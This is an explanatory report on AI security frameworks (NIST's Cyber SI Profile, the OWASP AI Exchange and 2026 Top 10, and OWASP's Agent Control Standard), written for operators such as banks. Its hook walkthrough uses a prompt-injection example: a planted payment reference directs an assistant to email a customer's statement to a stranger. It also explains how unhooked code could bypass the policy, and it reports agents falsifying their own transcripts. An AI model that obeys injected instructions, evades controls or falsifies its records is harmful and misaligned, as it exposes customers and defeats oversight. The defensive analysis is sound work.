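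People who commented on the draft also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which fills many of its entries. They found it ambiguous, and it might conflict with regulations or an organisation's own definition of standard practice. NIST prefers to define the phrase as meaning that it found no AI-specific considerations and that the organisation's existing security activities are sufficient, within acceptable risk. Another option in the slides is to remind organisations to apply their safeguards to the AI system's components, integrations, outputs and actions. That wording seems safer, because a bank with excellent controls on its email server may never have applied them to email that an assistant sends.

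Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The next step is an initial public draft, and a second may follow before the final version. An operator can draw ideas from the December text, but its ratings are not a good basis for an audit.

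### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP has two main bodies of guidance on AI security. One is the AI Exchange, a free online guide to threats and controls for predictive and generative AI. Its entries on controls typically give an objective, implementation instructions, limitations, and any gaps in the coverage of ISO standards.

The entry on sensitive output handling, for example, recommends scanning answers, warns that encoded data can evade the scan, and says that no ISO/IEC standard covers the control yet. The limitations are especially useful to a buyer, because vendors have little reason to advertise them. The notes on standards help an organisation with an ISO certificate find controls that its certification may not have covered.

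Contributors to the AI Exchange also supplied text for ISO/IEC 27090 and for the European drafts that support the AI Act. NIST draws on the Exchange too, and Megas and colleagues list it as a reference for many of their outcomes, including the one on permissions. So a bank that finds the same recommendation in OWASP's guide, an ISO standard and a NIST draft may have found one group's judgement three times. The repetition shows that experts accept the advice, but it adds little evidence that the control works.

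### The 2026 Top 10

The Top 10 for LLM Applications is shorter and better known. It comes from a separate OWASP group, the GenAI Security Project, and ranks the main risks for software built on language models. Earlier editions relied mainly on practitioners' judgement. According to OWASP (2026), the project also tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third. It means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security products for agents, says this is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. He has a commercial interest in the result, but it fits the research on tool permissions and the EchoLeak flaw.

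Improper output handling, in which another program uses a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. Operators should still encode output, because the remedies take little effort and are worth having even against a less common problem. If the risk fell partly because developers had already adopted them, removing them would bring it back.

Incident data are better than opinion alone, but they are biased because some failures are much easier to notice than others. People notice immediately when an agent deletes a database, but they may never record an answer that reveals one customer's address to another. Suppose one kind of flaw causes 1,000 incidents, of which people report 5%, and another causes 200, of which they report half. The record then contains 50 incidents of the first kind and 100 of the second, although the first is five times as common.

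A ranking across all kinds of applications is also a poor guide to any particular one. For example, if the bank's assistant had no tools, excessive agency would matter much less than disclosure of customer records. The list is most useful for checking whether a threat analysis has missed anything, including less obvious risks such as the exposure of hidden context.

The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours. That shows wide interest, but it doesn't show how many organisations changed their systems as a result.

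### The Agent Control Standard

Rules for tools are only useful if the software that runs the agent enforces them. Each agent framework may do this differently, so a bank with a customer assistant on one framework and a staff assistant on another may have to write and maintain every rule twice. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to solve this problem. OWASP announced on 2 September 2026 that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation.

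OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* states that an agent should be inspectable, traceable and instrumentable. An agent is inspectable if an operator can find out what it is and what it can access. In practice, this calls for a live inventory of agents, models and tools that is updated when a connector gains a new ability. An agent is traceable if there is a record of what it did and why, and instrumentable if the operator can attach controls to it while it runs.

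The controls attach at hooks, which are points in the agent's work where the platform pauses and calls other software. At each hook, a policy determines whether the work may continue. The policies are declarative, meaning the operator states the condition that must hold and the platform checks it. The standard defines how platforms offer the hooks and how policies act through them, but the operator still has to write the policies.

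#### One email through the hooks

Suppose Priya Shah asks the bank's assistant to email her March statement, and a payment reference in her records tells the model to send it to a stranger instead. The bank's policy, written here in plain words and not in the standard's own format, might be:

```
before sending an email:
    if the recipient is the address on the customer's file, allow
    otherwise, block and alert staff
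```

The request could then go through these steps:

1. **Inventory.** The bank's inventory lists the email tool among the assistant's abilities, so staff know that it needs a policy.
2. **Retrieval.** The search returns the payment reference. A hook at this point lets the bank inspect the text, or note that the session now contains something an outsider wrote.
3. **Tool call.** The model asks to send the statement to the stranger's address. The platform pauses before the email tool receives anything, and passes the proposed recipient and the session's details to the policy.
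4. **Decision.** The address doesn't match the one on Priya's file, so the policy blocks the call.
5. **Trace.** The platform records the proposed call, the decision and the rule behind it. Together with the record of the retrieval, this lets an investigator find the payment reference.

The policy checks only the recipient, so an email to Priya's own address would pass even if the statement contained another customer's transactions. The bank would need a second rule to check the content.

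The protection also depends on every route passing through a hook. If the assistant could run arbitrary code with internet access, it could send the statement without using the email tool, and the policy would never be applied. The hooks and traces should be outside the agent's control, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Hooks also take time. An agent that runs for 50 steps with four hooks in each needs 200 decisions. At 10 milliseconds each, they add two seconds, which is tolerable. If a language model took one second to make each decision, they would add more than three minutes. Simple rules in ordinary code should therefore handle most hooks, leaving slower checks for a few risky actions. If the policy software fails, outgoing email should be blocked, as it should be when a filter fails.

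#### A similar name from Microsoft

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and the Agent Control Standard are separate documents with the same initials, so a vendor that advertises "ACS support" could mean either one. Buyers should ask which document and version the product follows, because a policy written for one may not work with the other.

#### Adoption and effectiveness

The Agent Control Standard has little public evidence behind it so far. OWASP has endorsements from companies such as WitnessAI, which sells AI security products and sponsors the project. Neither OWASP's announcement nor its description of the standard includes the number of platforms that offer the hooks or results from testing them against attacks. The GenAI Security Project's 30,000 LinkedIn members suggest its reach but don't show how many people use the standard.

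The best evidence supports the general method of checking tool calls outside the model. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent's rules for tool calls withstood rewritten injections that got past comparable defences. That doesn't show that platforms will place their hooks correctly or that operators will write good policies for them. A bank considering the standard could test both by submitting forbidden tool calls directly and counting how many get through.
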